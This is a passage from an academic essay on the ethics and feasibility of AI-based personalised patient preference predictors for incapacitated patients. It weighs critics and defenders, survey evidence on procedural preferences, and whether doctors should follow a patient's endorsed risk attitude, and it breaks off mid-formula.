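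Developers could fine-tune the language model on a patient's emails and health records, transcripts of her conversations with doctors, questionnaires she filled in during check-ups, and answers that relatives give about her after she loses capacity. They could train the model for more rounds on some material than on the rest, so that a medical questionnaire influences it more than a shopping history does. Doctors or relatives would then describe her situation and ask the model what she would want. Earp and colleagues hope the model can predict her treatment preference and her procedural preferences (such as how far to involve her family), and estimate how strong and how certain both are.

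They also suggest using choice experiments to identify values that people cannot easily report. The experiments could measure how much risk the cautious patient accepts for a given benefit, but they would not show what she thinks of her own answers unless somebody asked her.

In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin doubts that a language model is the right tool. Sharadin points out that models of the atmosphere also make predictions, but no amount of data would enable them to predict what patients want. Skill at predicting the next word does not necessarily carry over to medical preferences either. This is a fair objection to assuming that language models can predict preferences just because they predict words. But Centaur, which began as a model of text, came to predict laboratory choices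 well, so experiments should test whether language models can predict patients' choices.

Experiments on medical choices have had mixed results. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 predicted choices between treatments with 70.5% accuracy. In a further experiment, it scored 53% after seeing five of a patient's earlier answers and 64% after ten, and then stopped improving. Random guessing between two options would score 50%. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, which appears to describe the same project, reports that the patients were 50 artificial ones derived from real people's choices in a study of cancer care. Each answered 48 questions about pairs of treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost. GPT-4 was therefore extending a pattern of hypothetical choices, without emails or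 interviews to draw on.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 examples of a person's decisions about who should receive a donated kidney. The examples did little or nothing to improve the models' predictions of that person's other decisions. A simple neural network fitted to the same 20 examples was right 82% of the time when people had to choose, and 76% when they could also be undecided. Developers may therefore do better with ordinary statistical methods when their only evidence is people's choices. Language models should be better at using what people say, but neither of these tests measured that.

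Earp and colleagues (2026) are encouraged by the agents that Joon Sung Park's team built from two-hour interviews. They write that if a medical version came close to the agents' 85% accuracy, it would be much better than most surrogates. But the 85% is relative to how often people repeated their own answers, and the figures for surrogates are not. If patients repeated their answers to treatment scenarios 80% of the time, surrogates' 68% accuracy would also be 85% on that scale.

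Some of the same researchers now work on a version that learns from decisions in realistic scenarios. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from the National University of Singapore, describes a system that records how someone's priorities, such as a long life, comfort or independence, change from one situation to another. It then suggests treatments in new scenarios and shows the values behind each suggestion. Participants agreed with an early prototype's suggestions 86.7% of the time. Such agreement is most informative if people decide before they see a suggestion, since a well-argued suggestion can persuade them. Because the system represents values, it comes closer to capturing endorsement than the other tests do. But a person can agree with a suggested treatment and still dislike the priorities that make it attractive to her.

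### The choice she would make and the choice she would want

Even if a program could predict the cautious patient's choice perfectly, her doctors would need to know whether to follow the prediction. Schwan, a critic of Earp and colleagues, asked whether their personalised predictor should aim at the choice a patient would actually make or at the one most consistent with her values and fundamental commitments. In their reply, they choose the second. They describe a patient whose morbid fear of needles kept her from consenting to intravenous drugs while she had capacity. They argue that doctors should not withhold the drugs because of that fear once she is incapacitated, and that a good predictor should set aside irrational fears, weakness of will and temporary emotional states.

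This is close to saying that the program should predict endorsed preferences. It works well for the fear of needles, since few people would want that fear to decide their treatment. The cautious patient is a harder case, because her caution has lasted for twenty years, so it is hardly temporary, and wanting to avoid serious complications is not irrational. Whether her refusals count as weakness of will depends on what she meant by wishing she were braver.

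The answer to Schwan also changes what would count as a successful test. Earp and colleagues propose to validate predictors by giving people hypothetical scenarios and comparing their stated preferences with the predictions. Where possible, researchers would also question patients who are about to lose capacity, and ask them again if they recover. Both methods are sensible ways to check whether a program predicts what people say they would choose. But if a participant who is terrified of needles truthfully answers that she would refuse the drip, a program that correctly identified her deeper preference would be marked wrong.

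People's answers to hypothetical questions may come somewhat closer to what they endorse than their real choices do. Earp and colleagues noted in 2024 that people may give socially desirable answers to imagined scenarios and then choose differently in real ones. This is a problem for predicting behaviour, but a person who isn't facing the real decision may describe the choice she would like to make, which is partly what a surrogate wants to know. She may also describe the choice she thinks will impress the researcher.

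It would help to ask a second question after each scenario, "If you could not decide for yourself, would you want your doctors to do what you have just chosen?" Most people would presumably say yes. Those who said no would include people like the cautious patient, and her surrogate would learn more from a program's accuracy for this group than from its accuracy for everyone.

### Whether a program can use a patient's reasons

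Starke and Jox, who co-authored the Swiss test, were among the critics of personalised predictors the year before it appeared. In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024), they argue that respecting a patient's autonomy means understanding and applying the personal reasoning behind her preferences. Surrogates can do this because they have shared parts of her life, while a language model only reproduces statistical patterns in text. On this view, a correct prediction is not enough to respect her autonomy, since a program could be right by accident.

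Earp and colleagues reply that this holds programs to a higher standard than people. If Grandpa has told his daughter that he does not want treatment when his chance of recovering from a coma is below 25%, doctors will take her word, even if she does not know why he chose that number. Many patients cannot explain their preferences either. Knowing whether Grandpa wants the treatment, even without knowing why, is useful to anyone who cares about his autonomy.

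That is a good reply if the aim is to find out what Grandpa would choose, but it fits badly with the later claim that predictors should discount irrational fears. Without knowing something about a patient's reasons, nobody can tell whether she refused a drip because of a phobia or because of a considered objection to the drug. If predictors are to identify endorsed preferences, reasons matter more than Earp and colleagues allow in this reply.

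Their second answer, which helps with this, is that a language model can state reasons, whether or not it understands them, and people can then assess those reasons. In their example, the model predicts that John would not want to be kept alive if he could no longer communicate with his family. It supports this with an email of 6 June 1990, in which John told his friend Jack how sad he was that Jack's father could not communicate after a stroke, and said that he would never want to be kept alive like that. Relatives can look for the email. If they find it, they can consider how old it is, whether grief influenced what John wrote, and whether he ever said anything different.

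The email would be evidence about John, but it might not explain the model's prediction. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, notes that we currently can't reliably trace a fine-tuned model's output back to a particular item in a patient's data. The model might have based its answer on general patterns and then cited an email that seemed to support it. Surrogates should therefore judge the email on its own merits and not count the prediction as independent evidence for the same conclusion.

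A program's answer may also depend on how someone words the question. Starke and Jox point out that we would not rely on a surrogate who favored or opposed life support depending on the phrasing. Sharadin adds that even the politeness of a prompt can change how a model performs. Earp and colleagues reply that people are also sensitive to framing, and that developers can combine the results of several prompts. Hospitals could ask the same question in twenty ways and treat divided results as a sign that the evidence is weak.

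However, a consistent result would not prove that the model had learned about the patient. Starke and Jox worry that the model may repeat the views most common in its original training data in phrases that sound like her. Testing the same model on the question before fine-tuning would provide a partial check. If the answer is identical, the patient's own data may have added nothing.

### Writing for an audience

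Several critics object that people's online writing is a poor guide to what they want. Earp and colleagues quote commentators who say that users post only the version of their lives they want others to see, and that fear of judgement affects what people say publicly about their preferences. A program trained on such posts might predict choices that fit the image a patient presented in public, rather than the choices the patient would make.

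Earp and colleagues reply that a predictor need not use social media, since it could use interviews, questionnaires and health records instead, and they would let people exclude their posts in advance. They also cite evidence that some people express themselves more freely online than face to face. Those who feel able to show their "true self" online tend to post more often and reveal more, so it might be possible to estimate whose posts deserve more weight. They add that people also perform when they plan their care with doctors and relatives. A patient may stress her religious or family values and play down her wish for independence.

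The way a patient presents herself on social media can be evidence of her higher-order preferences, even when it is inaccurate. If a cautious patient filled her page with photographs of mountains and remarks about courage, a program that took her posts literally would wrongly predict that she accepts risks. A more careful reader might infer that she wanted to be brave, but the posts would look the same if she only wanted her friends to think she was. It would help to know whether she said similar things to her sister, who already knew she was cautious.

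Private messages can be as insincere as public ones. Marchegiani imagines Alice, who belonged for most of her life to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people. She has begun to doubt this and has told a close friend, but she still repeats the church's view to her family because she fears their judgement. Both sets of messages are private, and only someone who knows about her fear could tell which to believe.

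### Unnecessary or unhelpful

Marchegiani argues that a personalised predictor faces a dilemma, using the case of Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. If Alice's data contain clear evidence of what she would want, such as a recent message to a friend about dreading life on a machine, her relatives should read the message. They can see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking, so the predictor is unnecessary. If her data contain nothing relevant, the model will still produce an answer, drawn from patterns in other people's text. That answer is unhelpful, and also misleading because it looks personal.

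When the evidence conflicts, Marchegiani expects the model to favour whatever Alice said most often. Hundreds of remarks to her family would outweigh a few to her friend, even though what she told her friend is more recent and more honest. Training the model for more rounds on important sources would not solve this, because both sets come from conversations with people close to her.

Marchegiani proposes a "patient preference retriever" instead. It would search a patient's messages and other data for passages that bear on the decision and show them word for word, with dates, sources and links. For Alice, it might show an email saying that she would not want to live "hooked up to machines" next to a message saying that she does not want to leave her children alone. Her relatives and doctors would weigh the two. A retriever would expose more of her private life than a predictor does, and it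 could miss relevant passages. It would also leave her family with the burden of deciding, which Marchegiani thinks is right.

The dilemma leaves out cases where evidence is plentiful but weak. Suppose a patient made five remarks, each of which is twice as likely to come from someone who would accept a risky treatment as from someone who would refuse it. One remark raises even odds only to 2 to 1, or about 67%. If the remarks are independent, all five together raise them to 2⁵ = 32 to 1, or about 97%. A program that only retrieves remarks could list all five, but tired relatives might not see how strong they are together. Earp and colleagues expect a personalised predictor to infer the general structure of a patient's preferences from such scattered evidence and apply it to situations the patient never discussed.

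Alice's case shows how such an inference can go wrong, because two hundred repetitions of a view to the same disapproving family are far from two hundred independent pieces of evidence. A model that counted them as independent would be confident for a bad reason. The reply therefore works only if developers can show that their model accounts for repetition and audience, and nobody has yet shown this for medical decisions.

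A program could also combine the two designs by retrieving passages, making a prediction from them and displaying both, much as the model in Earp and colleagues' example produces John's email. The passages would probably be more useful than the prediction for judging endorsement. The best evidence that the cautious patient disowned her caution may be a single message asking her sister to come and argue with her, and an average over everything she wrote could easily obscure it. Neither design would help if she only ever asked in person, because there would be no written record of the request.

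### Leaving the sorting to a program

Daus (2025), in *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy*, starts from the idea that autonomy is valuable partly because it lets people satisfy their preferences, but also because it lets them work out which preferences are more worth having. Daus draws on Kierkegaard and Heidegger, who thought that facing one's own death can prompt this kind of review. A person who remembers that her projects will end, perhaps soon, can better judge which of them matter.

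According to Daus, writing an advance directive makes people reflect on their preferences, because they have to consider which activities make life worth prolonging. Deciding for a dying relative can prompt the same reflection in a surrogate. Patients might skip it if they could tick a box that lets a program predict their wishes, and surrogates might skip it if they relied on the program's answer. Even if the predictions were better, people would then lose the reflection that makes their preferences their own.

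A patient who is already unconscious loses nothing in this way, because she can no longer sort out her preferences. Any harm comes earlier, when healthy people leave the matter to a program. Surrogates' chance to reflect on mortality also probably shouldn't count for much against a patient's interest in getting the treatment she would want. But the first half of the argument is important, because if autonomy is the capacity to review one's preferences, as Gerald Dworkin thought, then predicting the outcome of a review that never took place does not respect the patient's autonomy.

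In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (2025), Earp and colleagues replied to another critic, Annoni, who argued that autonomy also requires a person to take part in the decision. They agreed that respecting autonomy is more than satisfying preferences, and they now rank a patient's explicit statements about her treatment above any prediction. But most patients leave no usable instructions, and a prediction may then be among the best evidence available.

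Programs could also encourage reflection. Commentators have suggested that a predictor could draft an advance directive for a healthy person to correct, and the Singapore project aims to point out tensions among a user's values. If the cautious patient had read a draft with the line "prefers to avoid risk", she might have crossed it out and written what she wished instead, or she might have signed the draft without thinking.

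A program that people consult while they still have capacity can also change their preferences to fit its predictions, as the film service in Villiger's example could. In *Predicting and Preferring*, Sharadin imagines a doctor whose hospital's model has wrongly predicted that a patient prefers radiation to surgery. To protect the model's accuracy score, the doctor offers to show the patient pictures of surgical mishaps. No decent doctor would do this, but rewarding a model only for accuracy does nothing to discourage it from influencing preferences in similar ways. Predictions can't influence an unconscious patient or a survey respondent who never sees them. The risk is greatest for tools that repeatedly show people their predicted preferences and then learn from their replies.

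### Predictions for best-interests decisions

Most of these objections assume that the program is meant to reconstruct one patient's own decision. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, suggest another use. They grant, for the sake of argument, an implausibly strong version of the complaint that predictors rely on impersonal information. They argue that predictors could still help doctors and surrogates decide more accurately, consistently and quickly when they have to apply the best interests standard. Such decisions are common in intensive care, so the benefit could be large. They call this use a "safe harbour", in which developers could settle technical questions about predictors with relatively little controversy.

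The proposal avoids much of the difficulty about endorsement. If nobody knows anything about a patient's values, doctors who consult a survey of similar people are not overriding any wish they could have discovered. The cautious patient would not be in this position if someone could reach her sister.

A program meant to identify what is good for a patient needs a target other than what patients would choose. Peter Railton's traveller Lonnie wanted milk when water would have done him more good, and patients who answer a survey may be just as badly informed about ventilators. A prediction of what most people would choose is some evidence of what is good for a patient, but developers could improve on it by asking people who had the treatment whether they were glad of it. Their answers would still need correcting, because the survey would reach only patients who survived and recovered enough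 to reply.

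## Patients' preferences about how decisions are made for them

An unconscious patient might not have wanted her doctors to consult a program that predicts which treatment she would choose, even if its prediction were correct. Some people want their families to decide for them, some want a particular relative kept out of the decision, and some do not want anyone to use certain facts about them as evidence. Mainz calls these procedural preferences "second-order" and bases an objection to predictors on them. The strength of that objection depends on whether patients care about the procedure itself or only want whichever procedure is most likely to get them the right treatment.

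### Adam and his mother

Mainz's "objection from higher-order preferences" has five steps:

1. Many people care strongly about how others would decide for them if they lost capacity, and some care more about this than about which treatment they get.
2. Respect for autonomy normally gives doctors a reason to follow these preferences as well as preferences about treatment.
3. The two kinds of preference can lead to different treatments.
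4. Without evidence about which of the two a patient holds more strongly, there is no principled reason to put the treatment preference first.
5. So doctors who use a predictor by default may violate a patient's autonomy, even if the prediction is correct.

He offers this as a reason against predictors that other reasons could outweigh.

Adam, who wants his estranged mother to have no say, illustrates the third step. Bleeding in his brain has left him unconscious and on life support. He would prefer not to stay on it, but he never told anyone or signed a directive. His mother is convinced he would want to stop, while all his other relatives are convinced he would want to continue. If the doctors exclude her, as Adam wished, they will keep him on life support he does not want. If they follow his treatment preference, they will do what only she recommended. Mainz thinks ignoring Adam's wish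 to exclude her would be worse.

The conflict arises if the doctors can learn about Adam only from his relatives. But it is a weak argument against predictors, because a program could predict that he would refuse life support without any input from his mother. Adam's preferences about his treatment and about how it was decided would then both be met. The objection applies to predictors only when a patient dislikes prediction itself or wants a particular person to decide. Suppose Adam wanted his brother to decide, whatever the brother thought best. Doctors who let a program overrule the brother would satisfy Adam's preference about treatment by frustrating his preference about who decides.

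Some patients dislike prediction itself. Mainz cites a survey in which roughly 15% did not want their doctors to use a predictor. If the same percentage preferred not to stay on life support, he argues, defenders of the predictor would probably not think that figure alone justified keeping everyone on it by default. But hospitals must have some default, and in the same survey 79% wanted their doctors or relatives to use the prediction in some way. Among 100 such patients whose wishes are unknown, using a predictor would go against the wishes of about 15, while not using one would go against the wishes of about 79. The minority's objection is a good reason to find out which patients share it, but only a weak reason to withhold predictions from everyone.

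Relatives make predictions too, so Mainz thinks his objection applies to every method that relies on predicting what a patient would want. He exempts the approach in which doctors, when there is no directive, decide what is best for the patient. It is exempt only because he defines the relevant preferences as preferences about how others predict a patient's treatment choice. A patient who wants her family to decide has as much reason to object to doctors deciding alone as to doctors using a predictor. Mainz rejects the approach anyway, because it ignores patients' preferences altogether. He would keep the predictor and look for better ways to take procedural preferences seriously.

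### Predicting who would accept prediction

Doctors could find the 15 by predicting who they are, which Mainz thinks may be as important for autonomy as predicting treatment choices. But the best way to predict whether Adam would accept a predictor may be to use a second predictor. He might object to that too, so his doctors would first have to predict whether he would, and so on. If his treatment preferences don't take priority over his preferences about the first predictor, his preferences about the first may not take priority over his preferences about the second. Mainz concedes that people probably don't care equally about every level, so the regress may not be infinite.

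In practice, this regress of preferences about prediction should end quickly. Suppose a woman does not want a program to influence her treatment, and her hospital uses a separate program to identify patients who feel this way. If it identifies her correctly, her doctors will not use the treatment predictor, as she wanted. She could still object only if she opposed prediction even when it was used to honor that wish, and few people are likely to have thought about that.

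A more serious problem is that nobody knows how to make this prediction. In the survey, none of the 13 respondent characteristics tested was significantly related to whether people wanted a predictor in their own case. A program given only those characteristics would assign every patient about a 15% chance of objecting, so it would classify them all as willing and miss every objector. A patient's emails might contain better evidence, but a program would have to read them before anyone knew whether she objected to that.

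### Facts that a patient would not count

The philosopher Stephen John had already raised a narrower objection about the facts a predictor uses, which Mainz treats as an instance of his own. John imagines Jane, an elderly woman who has been an observant Catholic all her life. Her age and religion may both help predict which treatments she wants, but she regards only her religion as a reason for choosing one. Another woman, who is Catholic in name only and active in an association for retired people, might regard only her age as a reason. A predictor would use both facts for both women. For John, respecting Jane's autonomy also means deciding for reasons she endorses.

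Jane's attitude is closer to a higher-order preference in Frankfurt's sense than Adam's. She has a view about what should motivate her decisions, much like the self-governing policies that Bratman describes. Suppose she has often caught herself thinking "at my age, why bother?" and has resolved to ignore the thought. If older people refuse treatment partly because they think this way, a program that uses her age will give weight to the motive she has tried to exclude.

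Taken strictly, John's test would rule out most statistical predictors, since hardly anyone regards their region of birth as a reason to refuse a ventilator. Earp and colleagues mention a weaker test from the philosopher Collin O'Neil, which requires only that the patient would not reject the information as inappropriate. They think their personalised predictor does better by this standard than one that relies on broad demographic facts. But patients who don't mind a program using their age may strongly object to it reading their letters.

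Even the weaker test is difficult to apply. If developers delete Jane's age from her data, a model may still infer it from her pension, her prescriptions and her remarks about her grandchildren. To honour her wish, they would also have to check that the model's predictions no longer depended on her age.

### Tilquin's birthplace

E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler defended the predictor in the 2022 article that Mainz was responding to. They replied to Stephen John that a predictor uses facts as evidence, not as reasons. If people born in the American Midwest tend to refuse aggressive care at the end of life, a patient's Midwestern birthplace is evidence that she would refuse it, but her birthplace is not a reason for her doctors to withhold that care, and nobody has to treat it as one.

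They support this with an imaginary game show. Your spouse guesses which treatments you would want in a series of medical scenarios, and you win a million dollars if every guess is right. They assume nearly everyone would want their spouse to use whatever method worked best, even if it relied on facts they themselves would never treat as reasons. That is probably true, but the prize depends only on accuracy, so the example cannot show that accuracy is all people care about in a hospital.

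A patient may also understand the difference between evidence and reasons and still want a fact left out. Jardas and colleagues therefore make a second argument, about what autonomy covers. Others cannot respect an unconscious patient's autonomy by letting her decide, but they can respect it by helping her life go in line with her preferences and values. This applies only to preferences about her own life. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger on a train and coming to want very strongly that she succeed. A friend of Parfit's who helped the stranger might be kind, but would not be respecting Parfit's autonomy, because her success is not part of his life. It would become part of his life if he worked to bring it about or if she later used it to help him. The insertion of a breathing tube is part of a patient's life because it happens to her. Jardas and colleagues argue that her surrogate's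 reasons for agreeing to it are not part of her life, because they are neither something she does nor something that happens to her.

Jardas and colleagues consider the case of Tilquin, whom a car accident has left unconscious. Her surrogate, Suarez, has to choose between aggressive treatment in intensive care and supportive care until she dies. He does not know which she would want, but he knows that she was not proud of her birthplace and did not want anyone to consider it when deciding for her. The predictor has a 75% chance of matching her treatment preference if he lets a technician enter her birthplace, and a 55% chance if he does not. They conclude that Suarez should disclose it if his only goal is to promote her autonomy. He still faces a dilemma because he also has reason to respect her other wishes, but Jardas and colleagues think autonomy is usually more important.

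Suppose that getting the treatment she prefers is worth 1 to Tilquin, getting the other is worth 0, and having her birthplace left out is worth w. Using the birthplace is then worth 0.75 to her on average, and leaving it out is worth 0.55 + w. Suarez should leave it out only if w is greater than 0.20, which means Tilquin would have to care enough about it to accept a rise in the risk of the wrong treatment from 25% to 45%. That is a large increase in a matter of life and death, and she may never have imagined that her wish would increase the risk at all.

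Suarez should therefore probably disclose the birthplace. This conclusion depends on the size of the gap in accuracy, and it can hold even if Tilquin's wish does bear on her autonomy. When the gap is small, a weak procedural preference can be decisive. For example, the simple rule that Shalowitz and colleagues tested was about as accurate as surrogates, so a patient who slightly preferred her family to decide would lose almost no accuracy if they did.

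The claim about autonomy is also hard to extend from Tilquin to Adam. When Suarez uses a birthplace, nothing happens to Tilquin except the treatment that follows. But if Adam's mother has a say, she discusses his body with his doctors and exercises a power over him that he wanted to deny her, and that does seem to be something that happens to him. Suppose two unconscious women have the same operation, one because the friend she named agreed to it and the other because her violent ex-husband did. Both get the treatment they would have chosen, but the second woman has been wronged. Preferences about who decides, and about who reads one's private papers, seem more clearly to be matters of autonomy than preferences about which statistics a surrogate consults.

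The practical disagreement is smaller. Jardas and colleagues accept that a patient's opposition to the predictor would be an important reason not to use it, but they deny that this reason is based on autonomy. Wasserman and Wendler's *Response to commentaries* (2023) continued the debate with four commentators. Wendler and Annette Rid also co-authored the 2026 paper by Earp and colleagues, which treats the personalised predictor as optional. It would be the default if others knew that the patient wanted it, and otherwise families would have a say in whether and how to use it.

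### What patients say they want

In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether patients care more about who decides for them or about what gets decided. Much of the evidence since then comes from one survey at a hospital in Washington DC, which 1,169 patients answered, about 60% of those invited. Wendler and colleagues published the part about predictors in 2016. They asked patients to imagine losing capacity in a car accident, and described a database in which doctors could look up which treatments "people like you" would want, meaning people of the same gender and of similar age, education and cultural background.

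When first asked, 55% of respondents called it a good idea and 45% a bad one. In the next two questions, the researchers suggested that the information might make decisions less stressful for relatives and might raise the respondent's chance of getting the treatment she would want. They then asked how doctors should use it in the respondent's own case.

| Role of the prediction | Respondents who chose it |
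|---|---|
| Relatives see it and then decide | 54.1% |
| Doctors follow it unless relatives object | 17.7% |
| Doctors follow it even if relatives object | 7.1% |
| None | 15.2% |

The first three rows add up to the 78.9% that Refolo and colleagues report as support for predictors. About one person in six skipped the question, but even if all of them were opposed, support would still be about 66%. But only 7% wanted a prediction to prevail over their relatives, so a hospital could not use the 78.9% to justify letting predictions overrule relatives.

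The answers to the earlier question about accuracy support the same conclusion, since most respondents did not simply ask for the most accurate method. Only 13% chose to use whichever approach was more likely to lead to the treatment they would want, even if their relatives then did not help to decide. Another 55% wanted their relatives to have the prediction, 17% wanted whatever approach their relatives preferred, and 14% wanted their relatives to help decide without the prediction. Many of the 55% may have expected to get both accuracy and their family's involvement, so their answers do not show which they would give up.

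*Patients' priorities for treatment decision making during periods of incapacity* (Rid, Wesley and colleagues, 2014) reports what the same respondents wanted such decisions to achieve. At least 80% rated six of the eight listed goals as important. When asked which was most important, 38.8% chose getting the treatments they wanted and avoiding those they did not. Another 20.0% chose sparing their family stress or expense, 14.6% chose having their family help to decide, and 25.0% did not single out any goal.

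Getting the right treatment was the most common answer in this study, but fewer than four in ten respondents gave it, and 34.6% chose one of the two goals that concern their families. The figures therefore do not show that most patients care more about their treatment than about the procedure, although Mainz notes that Jardas and colleagues cite the study as evidence for this. Wanting to spare one's family is not strictly a preference about procedure, but it may affect which procedure one wants. Someone might prefer a doctor to decide so that her children do not have to, or welcome a prediction because it would ease their burden.

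Even if a patient leaves careful instructions about how decisions should be made for her, her surrogate may not feel bound by them. Howard and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, interviewed 26 experienced surrogates. Of these, 21 supported the idea of predictors, and the other five would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. A major theme of the interviews was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made.

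### Leeway to depart from instructions

Some patients would let others override even their explicit treatment preferences. In 1992, Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway doctors and surrogates should have to override that choice if doing so would be in the patient's best interests. Of the patients, 39% would give no leeway, 19% a little, 11% a lot and 31% complete leeway.

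In 2000, Christina Puchalski and colleagues asked two groups of hospital patients, one very old and the other seriously ill, whether others should follow their stated preferences about resuscitation if they lost capacity, or whether their family and doctor should decide. About 71% of the very old patients and 78% of the seriously ill patients preferred to leave the decision to their family and doctor.

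These answers are a problem for any method that aims only to predict a treatment choice. Suppose a dialysis patient says she would want to stop, but gives her daughter complete leeway. A program that predicts "stop" has identified her treatment preference correctly. But if her doctors stopped dialysis over the daughter's objections, they would go against what the patient asked for. And if the daughter chose to continue, researchers comparing her decision with her mother's answer would record an error, although she had used her leeway as her mother intended.

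An example from Jardas and colleagues also suggests that leeway matters. They imagine a 30-year-old who is temporarily unconscious and can expect fifty more good years after a short treatment. Her family may not refuse the treatment merely because they would prefer to. Jardas and colleagues argue that a refusal would require at least strong evidence that she would have refused the treatment herself or that she accepted whatever her family decided. If a patient's acceptance of her family's decisions could help to justify so drastic a refusal, her procedural preferences must have considerable authority.

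Giving leeway can also express a higher-order preference. The cautious patient might give her sister complete leeway because she distrusts her own timidity. Another patient might do the same because she cannot foresee the circumstances, or because she wants her family to be able to live with the decision. Doctors could not tell which of these motives a patient had just from how much leeway she gave.

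### Wanting the procedure or wanting the result

A patient may want her husband to decide only because she expects him to choose the treatment she would choose. Her preference about who decides is then a means to getting that treatment. One could test this by asking whether she would still want him to decide if that made her less likely to get it.

Many people seem to want their families involved partly as a way to get the treatments they would choose themselves. According to Jardas and colleagues, patients who want their families to decide often say their families know which treatments they want. Only 21.8% gave priority to involving relatives who did not know. Most objections to predictors in the Washington survey also concerned accuracy. Respondents wrote that they were unique, or that their relatives already knew what they wanted. Several objected in principle, because they feared that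 predictors would encourage stereotypes. One described himself as a gay Hispanic Catholic with a low income and denied that he would want the same things as every other such man.

Patients can be wrong about how accurately someone else would predict their wishes. If a woman wants her husband to decide only because she thinks he knows her wishes, and he would do little better than guess, following her instruction defeats its purpose. Ideally, someone would tell her this while she can still reconsider. Once she is unconscious, a doctor who wanted to set the instruction aside would also have to know that she had no other reason for it.

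*A qualitative investigation of selecting surrogate decision makers* found that many people would have reasons for choosing a surrogate besides expecting that person to decide as they would have. Surprisingly few participants mentioned how well the person knew their preferences, while some mentioned the person's social role, reciprocity, honesty or loyalty. This may help explain why Shalowitz and colleagues found that chosen surrogates were no more accurate than legally appointed ones at predicting patients' preferences. Choosing a surrogate for her loyalty may still be reasonable, because the patient is also deciding who will have power over them.

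Adam's preference is the clearest example of a preference held for its own sake. He wants his mother excluded whatever her opinion is, so learning that she had guessed correctly would not change his mind.

### Recording procedural preferences in advance

If people state their procedural preferences while they still have capacity, nobody has to predict those preferences, and the regress does not start. Rid and colleagues recommend that clinicians discuss and document patients' priorities for how others should decide, as well as their treatment preferences. On a short form, a patient could name who should decide and who should have no say, and state how much leeway the deciders have and whether they may consult a predictor. The patient could also choose between letting relatives see a prediction and having doctors follow it unless the relatives object. The Washington survey suggests that many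 people would agree to one of these and not the other, so a single box marked "yes" would not show which one a patient accepts.

Earp and colleagues want people to say in advance which types of information a personalised predictor may use. Tilquin could then exclude her birthplace, and Jane could exclude her age. If nobody obtained consent in time, they would let a surrogate give it or would limit the predictor to public material such as blog posts. The second option is convenient but weak, because someone who publishes a blog has not agreed to its use in deciding whether she lives.

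It would also help to tell people what they might lose if their wishes were followed. A doctor could ask Tilquin whether she would still leave out her birthplace if including it raised her chance of getting the right treatment from 55% to 75%. If she said yes, Suarez would know that w was greater than 0.20 and could leave it out in good conscience.

Patients can also authorise the use of predictions. Funer and Hempeler point out that a program's prediction differs in kind from a preference that a patient has formed deliberately, reflected on and explicitly authorised for later use. If a healthy person reads a predicted directive, corrects it and signs it, she removes much of that difference for the situations the directive covers. For other situations, she could instruct her doctors to follow the predictor. Doctors who did so would be carrying out her decision about procedure, even if the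 prediction was wrong.

Most people may never fill in such a form, since 71% of the respondents in Washington had no advance directive. For them, hospitals could adopt the survey's most popular option, giving relatives the prediction and letting them decide. Before showing relatives the prediction, a doctor should ask them whether the patient ever said who should decide for her, and whether she would have minded a program being involved, because they may find a prediction hard to disregard once they have seen it. If the cautious patient did once ask her sister to argue her out of a refusal, the sister could then say so.

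## Whether doctors should follow the risk attitude a patient endorses

Suppose the sister does tell the doctors that the patient once asked for help in overcoming a refusal. This is good evidence that the patient disowned her caution, but the doctors must still decide how to respond to it. Makins argues that doctors who choose for a patient should follow the risk attitude she endorses, even if she has usually acted on a different one. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published eleven commentaries on his article, and PhilArchive lists them along with his reply.

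### From a patient's values to her risk attitude

Makins starts from a principle that few people in medicine dispute, that doctors should defer to patients on how good or bad an outcome would be. A surgeon knows better than a pianist how likely an operation is to leave the pianist with a stiff hand, but the pianist should judge how bad that would be. Respect for autonomy supports this principle, because a doctor who chooses for a patient should try to approximate the choice she would make. Beneficence, the duty to promote her well-being, also supports it, because getting what she prefers is either part of her well-being or likely to promote it.

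Makins thinks both grounds extend to risk attitudes. If a doctor uses the pianist's view of how bad a stiff hand would be but his own view of which risks are worth taking, he may choose an operation she would have refused. If she prefers less risky options, that preference seems to bear on her well-being as much as her preferences between outcomes do.

He then gives two counterexamples to simple deference, the over-cautious patient and the habitual risk-seeker who thinks himself foolhardy. If doctors followed these patients' habits, they would choose a safe option for her and a risky one for him. Makins thinks both choices would be bad by the patient's own standards. He concludes that doctors should defer to the risk attitude a patient endorses. He relies on Dworkin and Frankfurt, who connect autonomy with endorsement, and on Railton's view that a person's good is what she would want herself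 to want.

The argument from well-being is weaker than the one from autonomy. Makins first says that preferences people have reflected on are at least as reliable a guide to their good as unreflective ones, and then that the risk attitudes they endorse are surely better evidence of it. The first claim is plausible, but the second fails for people like Emily, the chemistry student whose restlessness was a better guide to her good than her considered plan.

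The two grounds for deference, autonomy and beneficence, can also conflict. If the cautious patient endorses boldness only because she overestimates how often operations succeed, a bold choice may respect her autonomy and still be bad for her. In a commentary that PhilArchive summarises, Stephen Hanson argues that the two support deference well only if we consider them together.

### One decision under several risk attitudes

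In Makins's example, a doctor cannot tell whether a patient has a mostly harmless condition or a disabling one, and has to decide whether to give her a drug with unpleasant side effects. Makins gives no numbers, so suppose that the patient values life without symptoms or side effects at 10, life with the disabling disease at 0, and the outcome guaranteed by the drug at 7. Her condition has a 75% chance of being the harmless one. The expected utility of withholding the drug, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.5. This is more than 7, so by this measure the doctor should withhold the drug.

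The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed an alternative called risk-weighted expected utility. Buchak (2016), in *Why high-risk, non-expected-utility-maximizing gambles can be rational and beneficial*, explains that knowing how much someone values each result, and how likely she thinks it is, does not settle how she should value the whole gamble. She also has to decide how much the good possibilities should count against the bad ones. A risk function, r, represents that decision. For an option with two possible results,

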